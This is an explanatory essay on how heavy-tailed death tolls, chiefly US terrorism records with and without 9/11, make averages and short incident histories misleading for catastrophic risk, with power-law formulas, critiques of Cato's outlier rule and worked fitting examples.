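# Estimating catastrophic AI risk from incident records: what heavy-tailed US terrorism deaths show

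## Why an average can mislead when one event dominates

An incident record is a list of harmful events of one kind, with each event's date and the damage it did. Insurers and safety regulators estimate risk from such lists, often by dividing the total harm by the number of years, people or miles travelled. This works well for road accidents but badly for terrorism in the United States. Politically motivated attackers killed 3,577 people there between 1975 and 2025, according to the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank. The attacks of September 11, 2001 (9/11) account for 2,979 of those deaths, or 83 percent.

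An analyst holding the same record at the end of 2000 would have seen no attack with more than 168 deaths. Artificial intelligence now raises the same question of whether people can use a short record of harms to learn about a rare disaster missing from it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, warns that rare and severe events could come to dominate expected losses. Statisticians have studied this problem for longer in floods, wars and terrorism, and their terms and formulas come from that work.

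### Heights and death tolls

If five attacks kill 1, 1, 1, 2 and 95 people, the mean is 20 deaths (the total divided by five), but the median, the middle value when the numbers are in order, is 1. None of the attacks kills close to 20 people. The US record is similarly lopsided, with a median of 1 death per attacker and a mean of 17, which falls to about 3 without 9/11.

One extreme value barely changes the average height of a large group. *Anthropometric Reference Data for Children and Adults* (Fryar, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gives the average height of American men as 68.9 inches, or about 175 centimetres. Adding the tallest man ever measured, at 272 centimetres, to a group of 9,100 men of average height would raise the mean by a tenth of a millimetre. One extreme attack changes average deaths much more. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007)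 covers 9,101 deadly attacks worldwide since 1968, with a mean of 4.35 deaths. Without the 9/11 attack on New York City, which killed 2,749 people, the mean falls to 4.05. (The 2,749 excludes deaths in Washington and Shanksville, which the database records separately.) As a proportion of the mean, the New York attack's effect is about a thousand times as large as the tallest man's.

Death tolls have a heavy tail: very large events are rare, but far more common than they would be under a bell curve or an exponential distribution. City sizes are a more familiar example. The 600 largest US cities in the 2000 census had an average population of 165,719. The largest, New York, had 8 million people, but Clauset and colleagues calculate that if the populations had followed a bell curve, the largest city would have been about the size of Indianapolis, which had 781,870.

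*Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (Taleb, 2020) gives a test for telling the two kinds of quantity apart. If two people chosen at random have a combined height of 4.1 metres, which is very unusual, each is most likely about 2.05 metres tall. If they have a combined wealth of 36 million dollars, one most likely has nearly all of it and the other has about a thousand dollars. Terrorism deaths are like wealth, because in a year with very many deaths, a single attack usually caused most of them. Road deaths are more like height. Yearly US totals from 2014 to 2025 never changed by more than 11 percent from one year to the next, according to figures in the federal road safety agency's bulletin *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (NHTSA, 2026).

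### The power law

The heavy-tailed distribution that researchers most often fit to disasters is the power law. Under a power law, doubling the size of an event cuts its frequency by the same factor, whatever the starting size. Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* illustrates this with computer files. If 2-kilobyte files are a quarter as common as 1-kilobyte files, then 2-megabyte files are a quarter as common as 1-megabyte files. The probability density of an event of size x is proportional to x raised to the power −α, where α is called the density exponent and a lower α means a heavier tail. Doubling x divides the density by 2 to the power α, so α is 2 in the file example.

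Few real quantities follow a power law down to the smallest events, so analysts pick a tail threshold, x_min, and apply the law only above it. Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, use a threshold of 10 deaths for terrorist attacks worldwide and a fitted α of 2.4 ± 0.1.

What a planner usually wants is the exceedance probability: the chance that an event, or a period, brings harm of at least a stated size. The "100-year flood" is an exceedance probability under another name, a flow that a river has a 1 percent chance of reaching or passing in any one year. For a single event from a power law, the exceedance probability is

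$$P(X \ge x) = \left(\frac{x}{x_{\min}}\right)^{-(\alpha-1)}$$

and the mean size of the events above the threshold is

$$\text{mean} = \frac{\alpha-1}{\alpha-2}\,x_{\min} \qquad \text{for } \alpha > 2.$$

With α = 2.4 and a threshold of 10 deaths, attacks at or above the threshold kill 35 people on average, but about five in six of them kill fewer.

The mean is infinite when α is 2 or less. If events are sorted into tenfold bands by death toll (10 to 100, 100 to 1,000, and so on), each band holds fewer events than the one below it, but those events are deadlier. At α = 2.4, each band contributes about 40 percent as many deaths as the one below, so the running total levels off. At α = 2, every band contributes the same number of deaths, so the total grows without limit as bands are added. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is infinite when α is 3 or less. Its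 threshold is higher because squaring gives large events more weight. Terrorism, with an α of 2.4, therefore has a finite mean but an infinite variance, so the textbook margin of error around an average, which depends on the variance, does not apply.

A fitted curve can have an infinite mean even though any actual list of deaths has a finite average. Newman explains that the average of one sample is then an unreliable guide to the average of the next, because every so often a sample's average must be enormous. Newman's fit to wars between 1816 and 1980, measured by battle deaths relative to population, has an α of 1.8, which is in the range where the mean is infinite. No war can kill more people than exist, so in practice an infinite mean in the fitted curve means that the average depends heavily on where the curve stops.

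Here α always means the density exponent, as it does in Newman and Clauset. Taleb uses α for the exponent of the exceedance probability, which is smaller by exactly 1. The terrorism figure of 2.4 is therefore 1.4 in Taleb's convention, and a reader who mistook that 1.4 for a density exponent would wrongly conclude that the mean is infinite.

### How much harm a record can miss

Without 9/11, the deadliest attack in the worldwide record that Clauset and Woodard used is a set of coordinated truck bombings in Sinjar, Iraq, in August 2007, which killed about 500 people. How much of the expected harm would come from attacks larger than any on such a list?

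Events of size x contribute x times their probability density to the mean. Adding up these contributions from x to infinity, and dividing by the same sum taken from the threshold upward, gives

$$\text{share of expected harm from events above } x = \left(\frac{x}{x_{\min}}\right)^{-(\alpha-2)}.$$

For a threshold of 10 deaths and α = 2.4, attacks that kill at least x people account for a share (x/10)^−0.4 of expected deaths. For x = 500, that share is 21 percent. The table repeats the calculation for a slightly heavier tail, with a catastrophe defined as an attack at least as deadly as the one on New York.

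| Attacks killing 10 or more | α = 2.4 | α = 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Median deaths | 16 | 18 |
| Mean deaths | 35 | 60 |
| Chance that one attack kills at least 500 | 1 in 239 | 1 in 109 |
| Chance that one attack kills at least 2,749 | 1 in 2,600 | 1 in 845 |
| Share of expected deaths from attacks above 500 | 21% | 46% |
| Share of expected deaths from attacks above 2,749 | 11% | 33% |

So a record whose largest event killed 500 people misses about a fifth of the expected harm if α is 2.4, and nearly half if α is 2.2. The lower value is plausible. When Clauset and Woodard refitted their model to random resamples of the data, 15 percent of the refits produced a threshold of 4 or 5 deaths, with an average α of 2.21.

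The two cases differ mainly in attacks larger than any on the list. Attacks of up to 500 deaths contribute 28 deaths to the mean in one case and 33 in the other, while attacks above 500 contribute 7 and 27. The larger attacks therefore account for four fifths of the gap between the means of 35 and 60.

The formula also assumes that the power law has no upper limit. If no attack could kill more than 100,000 people, the missing shares would drop from 21 to 19 percent and from 46 to 36 percent. A ceiling reduces the missing share more when the tail is heavier, and the data below 500 deaths don't indicate where that ceiling is.

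The size of the largest event in a record is partly luck. *What You See and What You Don't See* (Taleb, 2020) averages over that luck to derive the expected share of the mean that comes from events larger than any in a record of n independent events. With a density exponent of 2.4, this share is 24 percent for 100 events above the threshold and about 12 percent for 1,000, so ten times as much data only halves it. For a bell curve, the share is negligible compared with ordinary sampling error.

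Taleb notes that the sample mean is right on average over many samples, as long as the true mean is finite. Most samples give a mean that is too low, but the few that contain a giant event give one high enough to make up the difference. In one simulation, with a density exponent of 2.25 and 1,000 observations, the sample mean fell below the true mean about 80 percent of the time. So a US record that stops in 2000 probably understates the long-run death rate from terrorism, while one that includes 9/11 may well overstate it.

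### What a forecast takes for granted

The formulas so far concern one event at a time. A forecast covers a period, and that requires assumptions about how events arrive.

If each year carries a 1 percent chance of the 100-year flood, a house on the flood plain has a 26 percent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰) of at least one such flood during a 30-year mortgage. This calculation comes from *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row*, an explainer by the US Geological Survey. It depends on stationarity, the assumption that the process producing the events does not change over the period. That assumption often fails for rivers. Paving over a valley sends more rain into the river and a new reservoir holds some back, so the size of the 100-year flood may change.

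Independence means that one event does not affect the likelihood or size of another, as with rolls of a die. The three database entries for 9/11 are not independent, since one group planned the attacks together for one morning. Statisticians call events "independent and identically distributed" when every event size comes from the same distribution and none depends on the others. Clauset and colleagues call this an idealization and say that many terrorist attacks are correlated. Clauset and Woodard defend it only for the whole world over long periods, where they think local connections have little overall effect.

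Incident counts also depend on exposure, the amount of activity that could have produced an event. US road deaths rose 7 percent from 2019 to 2020, but people drove less during the pandemic, so deaths per 100 million vehicle miles rose 21 percent, from 1.11 to 1.34. NHTSA can calculate that rate because the government estimates miles driven. For terrorism, the matching figure would be the number of attacks attempted, and for AI it might be hours of use. Without such a figure, few incidents could mean that an activity is safe or that little of it has happened yet.

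### A warning and a method

Two claims come out of this work, and people often run them together.

Averages and quiet records can mislead when the tail is heavy. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* gives the example of an engineer who builds a levee to the height of the worst flood on record. That flood was higher than every flood before it, so a levee built by the same rule a year earlier would have failed. The same problem affects comparisons between risks. The Cato Institute puts an American's chance of dying in a terrorist attack at about 1 in 4 million a year, against 1 in 14,000 for other homicides, and concludes that terrorism is a small threat. The figure is a sound description of the 51 years it covers, and Cato says it is not trying to estimate an unobserved universe of attacks. Using the figure as a forecast, however, assumes that the one giant event in the record is typical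 of half a century, and the average alone cannot show whether it is.

The other claim, a much more hopeful one, is that the many small events can be used to estimate the odds of the large ones. The analyst estimates α from the whole tail, then calculates the mean, or the chance of a catastrophe, from the fitted curve. Taleb recommends this over averaging the data directly, and *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) does it for war deaths, calling the result the "shadow mean". Clauset and Woodard applied the same logic to 13,274 deadly attacks and concluded that the size of 9/11 was not a statistical outlier. The method can work only if large attacks follow the same distribution as small ones, and Clauset and colleagues believe they found that they do.

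*Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014), a published reply, questions the extrapolation. It notes that a forecaster in 1864 who relied only on history would have expected no US president to be assassinated in the next 40 years, but three were. The reply concedes that the example is hardly definitive. The example illustrates this section's warning better than it counts against this particular method, because the forecaster had no smaller events of the same kind to extrapolate from.

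If a heavy tail is even plausible, a record without a catastrophe is poor reassurance. Estimating the probability of a catastrophe requires much stronger assumptions. The fitted curve must keep its shape beyond the largest event on record, and the process that produces the events must not change. Even if both assumptions hold, lowering α from 2.4 to 2.2 triples the estimated chance that an attack is as deadly as the one on New York.

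## Counting US terrorism deaths with and without the largest attacks

Estimating a risk from a record requires deciding which events belong in it, how to group them and when to start counting, and these choices can nearly double a total. *Countering Violent Extremism* (2017), by GAO, the office that audits federal programmes for the US Congress, gives 225 deaths from far-right and Islamist attacks in the United States between September 12, 2001 and the end of 2016. *Terrorism and Bathtubs* (Mueller and Stewart, 2018) gives only 117 deaths from terrorism of every kind for 2002 to 2016. GAO took its figures from a database of crimes by extremists. Mueller and Stewart counted only incidents with a political, economic, religious or social goal, and dropped any that were not clearly terrorism.

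### What counts as a terrorist killing

Alex Nowrasteh, who compiled the Cato Institute's record, also defines terrorism strictly. The killer must not be a state, and must have planned the attack and wanted to further a political, ideological, religious or social cause. The record therefore excludes the gunman who killed 26 people at a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in 2017, because he was pursuing his estranged wife's family. Adding those 26 deaths would hardly change the full total of 3,577, but it would raise the total without the two largest attacks by 6 percent.

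The ideological categories also depend on judgement. Nowrasteh and three other researchers classified each killer separately and agreed 95.7 percent of the time, so they applied the same definitions consistently, but other compilers define the categories differently. GAO's source lists no killings by the far left between 2001 and 2016. It defined the far left mainly by extreme views on animal rights and the environment, while Cato's left-wing category also includes black supremacist and anti-white attackers.

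A study of how large attacks can get has to measure severity as the harm from one attack, but Cato lists attackers. An earlier version of its list, from September 2025, divided the victims of each attack equally among the people who carried it out, so 9/11 became 19 entries of about 157 deaths each. This doesn't change the total number of deaths, but it would shrink the largest value in the data from 2,979 to about 157.

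Nowrasteh counts deaths because they are easier to compare and to count accurately than other harms, whereas injuries range from scratches to amputations. Using property damage would have made the total depend even more on a few attacks, since three of them (the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, Oklahoma City and 9/11) account for well over 99 percent of the damage.

### Three versions of the same record

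The second-deadliest attack in Cato's record is the 1995 bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City by right-wing extremists, which killed 168 people. Nowrasteh reports the totals with every attack included, without 9/11, and without both 9/11 and Oklahoma City. The deaths per year below and the middle figure for the odds are calculated from those totals.

| | All attacks | Without 9/11 | Without 9/11 and Oklahoma City |
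|---|---|---|---|
| Killers | 208 | 189 | 186 |
| Deaths, 1975–2025 | 3,577 | 598 | 430 |
| Islamist share | 87% | 23% | 32% |
| Right-wing share | 10% | 61% | 45% |
| Left-wing share | 2% | 11% | 16% |
| Other or unknown | 1% | 5% | 7% |
| Deaths per year | 70 | 12 | 8 |
| Annual odds of death | 1 in 4 million | 1 in 24 million | 1 in 33 million |

The middle column needs the most careful reading because it excludes 9/11, the largest Islamist attack, but includes the Oklahoma City bombing, which accounts for 46 percent of all right-wing deaths. When only 9/11 is excluded, right-wing terrorists account for most of the deaths. When Oklahoma City is excluded as well, they still account for more deaths than any other group, but no longer a majority. Including the bombing also raises the ratio of right-wing to left-wing deaths from 2.9 to 5.3, according to Cato's summary of the study.

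In the study's findings, Cato describes the last of the three odds, 1 in 33.1 million, as a "triennial" chance (the chance over three years), but in the conclusion it describes the same figure as annual. The annual label is correct. The 430 deaths in 51 years average 8.4 a year, and odds of 1 in 33.1 million then imply a population of 279 million, which is about the US average for the period. The three-year chance would be about 1 in 11 million.

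Small corrections also matter more when the largest attacks are excluded. Cato first published a total of 3,597 deaths, and Nowrasteh cut it by 20 after readers pointed out killers who did not belong on the list. Those 20 deaths are 0.6 percent of the full total but almost 5 percent of the 430 that remain without the largest attacks.

### Orlando

Without 9/11 and Oklahoma City, the June 2016 shooting at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando, Florida, which killed 49 people, dominates parts of the record. Its share of the deaths depends on the category and the dates.

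Before the Orlando shooting, jihadists had killed 45 people in the United States since 9/11, according to figures from the think tank New America in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Orlando Massacre and Global Terrorism*. The journalist Peter Bergen put the total at 94 after the shooting, in testimony that the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats published. *Left-Wing Terrorism and Political Violence in the United States* (2025), from the think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), gives 82 deaths from jihadist attacks over the decade to July 2025.

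| Record | Deaths | Orlando's share |
|---|---|---|
| Cato, all ideologies, 1975–2025, without the two largest attacks | 430 | 11% |
| GAO, far-right and Islamist, September 12, 2001 to 2016 | 225 | 22% |
| Cato, Islamist, 1975–2025, without 9/11 | 139 | 35% |
| GAO, Islamist, September 12, 2001 to 2016 | 119 | 41% |
| Cato, all ideologies, 2014–2016 | 110 | 45% |
| Bergen's testimony, jihadist, since 9/11 | 94 | 52% |
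| CSIS, jihadist, decade to July 2025 | 82 | 60% |

Orlando accounts for more deaths than any other attack in Cato's Islamist total without 9/11, but not for most of them. It accounts for more than half of the deaths in Bergen's count and in CSIS's count for the decade. It also accounts for more than half of Cato's Islamist deaths for 2014 to 2019, which were a little under half of the 181 deaths in those years. Mueller and Stewart count 49 deaths from Islamist terrorism in 2016, all of them from Orlando. A single attack can make up a larger share of the deaths when the category is narrower and the period is shorter.

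A single attack can also decide which group ranks as deadlier. GAO counted 119 deaths from Islamist attacks and 106 from far-right attacks, but without the Orlando shooting the Islamist count would be 70. A year before that shooting, The Intercept's *The Greatest Obstacle to Anti-Muslim Fearmongering and Bigotry* (2015) reported New America's finding that right-wing attackers had killed 48 people since 9/11 and jihadists 26. The comparison was accurate at the time, but within about a year the jihadist count had more than tripled, and the Orlando shooting accounted for over half of the increase.

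A single large attack can also distort comparisons between types of attacker. CSIS's *Jihadist Terrorism in the United States* finds that over the past 20 years, jihadists in direct contact with a foreign terrorist organization killed an average of five people per attack, while those without such contact killed an average of seven. CSIS attributes much of this difference to the Orlando attack, so the gap is weak evidence that foreign contact makes attackers less deadly.

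### Cato's rule for removing attacks

Nowrasteh did not pick 9/11 and Oklahoma City by eye. An ordinary outlier test measures how many standard deviations an event lies from the mean, but 9/11 inflates the standard deviation so much that every other attack looks typical. Cato's rule uses medians, which one giant event cannot move. It gives each attack a score:

$$z_i = \frac{0.6745\,(y_i - \tilde{y})}{\text{MAD}}$$

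Here y_i is the natural logarithm of the deaths in attack i, and ỹ is the median of those logarithms. MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the logarithms from ỹ. The constant 0.6745 makes the score comparable to a number of standard deviations if the logarithms follow a bell curve. An attack scoring above 3.5 counts as an extreme event. Oklahoma City scores 4.31 and 9/11 scores 7.31.

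Oklahoma City's score makes it possible to work out the cutoff in deaths. A score of 4.31 for 168 deaths fits a median of 2 deaths per attack and a MAD equal to the logarithm of 2, which puts the cutoff at about 73 deaths. Orlando scores about 3.1 and stays in. (Those values would give 9/11 a score of 7.1 rather than 7.31. Fitting both published scores instead moves the cutoff to about 77 deaths, which makes no difference to Orlando.)

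The rule fails when most events are the same size. Nowrasteh says the results are similar when the calculation uses attackers instead of attacks, but 56 percent of the attackers killed just one person. If more than half the entries are exactly 1, the median logarithm and the MAD are both zero, and the formula divides by zero. Records full of minor incidents will often have this problem.

A deeper problem is that the rule would flag about 1 in 24 events from a true power law as outliers, whatever the exponent α. Nowrasteh describes the deaths as following a power law, and says that the extreme events would be called outliers only if the data followed a bell curve. The logarithms of power-law sizes follow an exponential distribution. Measured from the logarithm of the smallest size, their median is 0.693/(α − 1) and their MAD is 0.481/(α − 1), so the cutoff falls at 3.19/(α − 1). The chance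 that an event exceeds it is e^−3.19 for every value of α. If the logarithms followed a bell curve, the chance would be about 1 in 4,000.

So on power-law data the rule regularly removes events that belong to the same distribution as the rest. With α = 2.4, the worldwide estimate from the previous section, the discarded 4 percent of events would account for 40 percent of the expected deaths. A high score shows that an attack was far larger than the typical one, but it doesn't show that the attack came from a different process or that another like it is unlikely.

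### Does dependence on two attacks show that the problem is small?

Nowrasteh also concludes from the three versions of the record that terrorism must be a very small problem, because leaving out two attacks so radically changes the total and the ideological shares. Nowrasteh argues that a large problem would not depend on two events.

This doesn't follow, because removing the two largest attacks measures how concentrated the deaths are, not how many there are. If every attack in the record had killed a hundred times as many people, the total would be 357,700, and the two largest attacks would still account for 88 percent of it. Scott Alexander gave a real example on the blog Slate Star Codex in 2016. An earthquake killed about 100,000 people in Haiti on January 12, 2010, and a count that begins the next day makes earthquakes look harmless there. By contrast, Mueller and Stewart give 431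 drownings in American bathtubs for 2011, six times Cato's yearly average for terrorism with 9/11 included, and leaving out any two of them would barely change the total.

Cato's annual odds of 1 in 4 million are better evidence that terrorism has been a small threat than the argument from sensitivity, which adds no further evidence.

The main objection to removing the two attacks is that, in a heavy-tailed distribution, the removed events account for much of the risk. The remaining attacks killed 8.4 people a year, and at that rate it would take about 350 years to match the deaths on 9/11. An attack of that size therefore contributes more expected deaths than all the attacks left in Cato's preferred table combined if its chance of happening in a given year is more than 1 in 350. Nobody can tell from the table whether the chance is that high, because the table leaves out 9/11, the one relevant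 event.

Removing the largest attacks is easier to defend when the question is about trends or ideology. A chart of all deaths by year shows only two visible spikes. Without them, a reader can see that 2014–2016 was the deadliest three-year period, with 110 deaths, and that 2023–2025 came third, with 53. There is also good reason to exclude the 19 hijackers when asking what politically violent Americans usually believe, because they would otherwise dominate the answer. Nowrasteh publishes the figures all three ways and warns that a single attack could reverse the balance between left and right.

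Excluding 9/11 is hardly necessary for the trend test, which is a regression on the number of attacks in each three-year period, so 9/11 would count as one day of violence like any other. The estimated rise is about 7 percent per period, which Nowrasteh reports as not statistically significant. Compounded over 17 periods, 7 percent is nearly a threefold increase, so the data are compatible with a large rise as well as with none. Cato states that the number of killings is not increasing, but this claim is stronger than the result allows, and the regression counted attacks rather than deaths.

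Cato's summary also uses the total without 9/11 to describe the overall threat, saying that the remaining 430 deaths "represent the extent of the threat over the last 51 years". Excluding 9/11 is reasonable in a study of ideology, but those 51 years include 9/11, so the figure understates the threat over that period by a factor of eight.

### Lawnmowers and terrorists

A much more famous comparison left out 9/11 because of the dates it covered. In January 2017 the television personality Kim Kardashian tweeted a table of average yearly deaths in the United States in response to President Trump's proposed migrant ban. It listed 69 deaths from lawnmowers and 2 from immigrant jihadist terrorists. Britain's Royal Statistical Society made the 69 its International Statistic of the Year, and Liberty Vittert, one of the judges, praised its "insight into risk".

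The lawnmower average of about 69 deaths a year comes from official records of 689 deaths between 2005 and 2014, according to the World Economic Forum's *And the winner of the international statistic of the year is* (2018). The table's terrorism figures total 14 deaths a year for jihadists and the far right combined. They cover 15 years since 9/11 according to the same article, but Big Think describes the averages as covering the past decade. Both periods exclude the 9/11 attacks. Over Cato's 51 years, which include them, terrorists killed an average of 70 people a year, about the same as lawnmowers.

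Alexander had already complained about this kind of window in the *Slate Star Codex* post about a newspaper's comparison of terrorism with falling furniture. Starting the count on September 12, 2001 gave 5 to 10 terrorism deaths a year, while starting it on September 10 gave 200. Alexander thinks neither is fair and sees no obviously right date. A longer window doesn't fully solve the problem, because 9/11 probably changed how ambitious terrorists were, how watchful the security services were, or both.

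Nassim Taleb objected to the award for a different reason, which he summarized as "your lawnmower is not trying to kill you". *Are lawnmowers a greater risk than terrorists?* (Fenton and Neil, 2018) explains this objection at more length. Lawnmower deaths are independent accidents, so the yearly total is very unlikely to double. Terrorist deaths share causes, because one group can kill many people in one attack and can attack again. A thousand New Yorkers could die in terrorist attacks next year, which could not happen with lawnmowers.

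Lawnmowers killed an average of 69 people a year in 2005–2014, 72 in 2006–2015 and 76 in 2007–2016, so the average for the previous ten years was a good estimate of the next year's deaths. The same method would have greatly underestimated terrorism deaths in 2001.

Fenton and Neil add that the averages don't account for who is exposed or for existing security measures. People who don't mow lawns face no risk from mowers. They argue that terrorism deaths would rise drastically if governments dropped their security measures.

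The statistics magazine *Significance* printed both sides in *Lawnmowers versus terrorists* (Fenton, Neil and Thieme, 2018). According to the blog post *RSS Statistic of the year* (2018), Nick Thieme defended the figure as describing the past and giving readers a reference point for judging how many more Americans die from guns. That is fair, and the gun comparison would hold for almost any choice of years, since about 11,500 firearm deaths a year is nearly four times the number of deaths on 9/11. But in its award citation, the Society said that the figures highlight misunderstandings of risk, which goes beyond describing the past. Judging risk from these figures requires some reason to think that the years after 9/11 are typical.

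Mueller and Stewart try to rebut the heavy-tail argument in their reply to critics who objected to comparing the risks of terrorism and bathtubs. They argue that tornado deaths also vary, by up to twentyfold from year to year, yet people still analyse tornado risk sensibly. They say Taleb's examples of world-changing shocks suffer from selection bias, because he picks the surprises that turned out to matter and ignores those that didn't. They also say 9/11 has so far been an "aberration, not a harbinger", since hardly any other attack has done even a tenth as much damage.

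The tornado comparison is weaker than it sounds. In Mueller and Stewart's own table, terrorists killed 2,982 people in the United States in 2001, more than 350 times the average of about 8 a year from 2002 to 2016. Selection bias may be a fair criticism of a history of surprises, but a list of every deadly attack in the country would include 9/11 however important it was. The real disagreement is about whether 9/11 was an aberration. US data contain only one such event, which is too few to settle the question, so statisticians turned to worldwide records.

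To address security measures, Mueller and Stewart examined 124 Islamist plots against the United States between 9/11 and the end of 2017. Attackers carried out 27 of them in some form and killed people in ten, for an average of about six deaths a year. The authorities stopped the other 97. Most of those plotters were amateurs, and Mueller and Stewart think there might have been 12 or perhaps 18 deaths a year if the authorities had left them alone.

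That estimate is reasonable for the typical plot, but it is another average. The near misses in CSIS's study of jihadist attacks include an attempt to blow up Northwest Airlines Flight 253, which could have killed 289 people if the explosives had detonated properly. Averaged over those 16 years, those deaths would have added 18 a year.

### Counting attacks instead of deaths

Another way to keep one event from dominating is to count each attack once, however many people it kills. CSIS does this with a dataset of 750 terrorist attacks and plots in the United States from January 1994 to July 4, 2025, including plots police disrupted and attacks that hurt nobody.

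In the first half of 2025, CSIS counted five left-wing incidents and one right-wing incident, the first time in more than 30 years that left-wing incidents outnumbered right-wing ones. The left-wing incidents killed nobody, while the right-wing incident killed two people, the Minnesota legislator Melissa Hortman and her husband. During the same months, a jihadist killed 14 people by driving a truck into a crowd in New Orleans. CSIS attributes 13 deaths over the past decade to left-wing attackers, 112 to right-wing attackers and 82 to jihadists.

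Amy Cooter, an extremism researcher, told The Public's Radio, in *A report claims left-wing terrorism is rising*, that the five left-wing incidents CSIS counted are too few to infer a major increase. A rough calculation suggests that she is right, but that the drop in right-wing incidents is harder to dismiss. Left-wing incidents averaged 4 a year from 2016 to 2024. If they still occurred independently at that rate, about 1 half-year in 19 would have five or more. Right-wing incidents averaged 20 a year from 2011 to 2024, and on the same assumptions about 1 half-year in 2,000 would have one or none. Real incidents cluster, so both results are less unlikely than this calculation implies. In 2010, for instance, one man was responsible for five of the six attacks and plots against military targets in the jihadist data. Even so, the drop in right-wing incidents is far too large to be ordinary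 variation.

Incident counts, however, are more sensitive to definitions than death counts. CSIS classed more than 20 attacks on Tesla cars and facilities in early 2025 as economic vandalism and left them out, although many did serious damage and prosecutors sometimes sought terrorism enhancements. Including them as left-wing terrorism would have raised its count from five to more than 25. CSIS also thinks it misses many disrupted left-wing and right-wing plots, because less information about them becomes public than about jihadist ones. Nowrasteh counted only killings to avoid this kind of dispute.

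Attack counts help estimate how often attacks happen, but forecasting harm also requires knowing how large they are, and frequency and size can move in opposite directions. Jihadist attacks and plots fell from about 10 a year in 2013–2019 to about 3 a year from 2020 to January 1, 2025. The New Orleans attack, on the last day of that period, was the deadliest jihadist attack in the country since Orlando.

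## Testing for a heavy tail and fitting it

To fit a tail to a list of death tolls, an analyst checks whether the tail is heavy, estimates the density exponent α above some threshold, and then tests whether the fitted curve is believable. The most widely used method comes from *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007). Ten invented attacks illustrate the arithmetic. In order of date, they kill 12, 30, 10, 18, 120, 11, 45, 15, 13 and 22 people.

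### Quick checks

The maximum-to-sum ratio is the largest death toll so far divided by the total deaths so far, recalculated after each event. In the invented record, it is 43 percent after four attacks, rises to 63 percent with the attack that kills 120 people, and falls to 41 percent by the tenth attack.

If the mean is finite, the ratio of the largest toll to the sum of all tolls shrinks towards zero as the record grows. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* also applies the check to squared tolls, where the ratio shrinks only if the variance is finite. In the worldwide record of 9,101 deadly attacks, the New York attack accounts for 7 percent of the deaths but 82 percent of the sum of squared tolls, as would be expected if the mean were finite and the variance infinite.

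A ratio that stays high is weak evidence on its own, because the ratio can fall very slowly even when the mean is finite. *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020) describes a simulation with log-normal data, meaning sizes whose logarithms follow a bell curve. Log-normal data have a finite mean, but the simulated ratio never reached zero and behaved much like the ratio for real epidemics.

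The next check is to plot, for each death toll, the share of attacks that were at least that deadly, with both axes logarithmic. A power law gives a straight line with a slope of −(α − 1), while an exponential curves downward more and more steeply. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch prefer this plot to a histogram because a histogram of the same data is much noisier at the deadly end.

The mean excess is the average amount by which events above a threshold exceed it. In the invented list, it is 22 deaths above a threshold of 10, 34 above 20 and 53 above 30. An exponential distribution would have the same mean excess at every threshold. For a power law, the mean excess rises linearly with the threshold u and equals u/(α − 2), so with α = 2.4 it is always two and a half times the threshold. The figure of 53 is based on only two attacks, and the right-hand end of a mean-excess plot is nearly always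 this unreliable.

*A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions* (2023) points out a more basic problem. The mean excess exists only if the mean is finite, and its sampling errors follow a bell curve only if the variance is finite too. Terrorism deaths probably have infinite variance. War deaths may not even have a finite mean, so Cirillo and Taleb's steep mean excess plot for wars is a sign of a heavy tail but can't be used to measure how heavy it is.

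### Estimating α

Under a power law, the logarithm of x/x_min has a mean of 1/(α − 1) for events above the threshold. Averaging the logarithms and turning the result upside down therefore gives α:

$$\hat{\alpha} = 1 + \frac{n}{\sum \ln (x_i/x_{\min})} \qquad \text{with standard error} \qquad \frac{\hat{\alpha}-1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here n is the number of events at or above the threshold. This is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the value of α that makes the observed tolls most probable. With a threshold of 10, the invented list gives these logarithms:

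| Deaths | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 15 | 18 | 22 | 30 | 45 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ln(x/10) | 0 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 1.10 | 1.50 | 2.48 |

The logarithms add up to 7.41, so α is 1 + 10/7.41 = 2.35, with a standard error of 1.35/√10 = 0.43. Taking logarithms limits the influence of the deadliest attack. If it had killed 1,200 people instead of 120, the mean toll would rise from 30 to 138, but α would fall only from 2.35 to 2.03.

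The formula assumes that sizes can take any value, but deaths come in whole numbers. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman correct for this by replacing x_min with x_min − ½, which treats a toll of 10 as anything from 9.5 to 10.5. The invented list then gives an α of 2.26 ± 0.40. The correction is accurate to about 1 percent for thresholds of 6 or more. Below that, the analyst needs software that solves the exact whole-number equation. Without the correction, the estimate can be far too high at low thresholds. On simulated whole numbers with a true α of 2.5 and a threshold of 1, it was 4.46.

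An older method is to fit a line to the logarithmic plot by least squares and estimate α from its slope. In the same simulations, with 10,000 values and a true α of 2.5, lines through a histogram gave estimates between 1.2 and 1.5. Estimates that low imply an infinite mean, although the true mean is finite, and their quoted errors of 0.1 or less were much too small. Lines through the exceedance plot gave better estimates, between 2.4 and 2.6. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026), which uses the maximum-likelihood procedure on cyber insurance losses, warns that a line can have a small least-squares error and still describe the data worse than another distribution would.

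### Choosing the threshold

In a real record, nobody knows in advance where the power law starts. Setting the threshold too low biases α by including small attacks that don't follow the law, and setting it too high discards good data. Maximum likelihood can't be used to choose the threshold, because each candidate leaves a different set of events to fit.

Clauset, Young and Gleditsch proposed a method for their terrorism data that has since become standard:

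1. Take one of the observed tolls as a candidate threshold, drop everything below it, and estimate α from the rest.
2. Compare the fitted curve with the data at every toll, and note the largest gap in the share of attacks. This gap is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance.
3. Repeat for every candidate, and keep the one with the smallest distance.

With the threshold at 10, the largest gap between the invented list and the fitted curve is at 30 deaths. Three of the ten attacks, or 30 percent, were at least that deadly, compared with 24 percent under the fitted curve, so the distance is 0.06.

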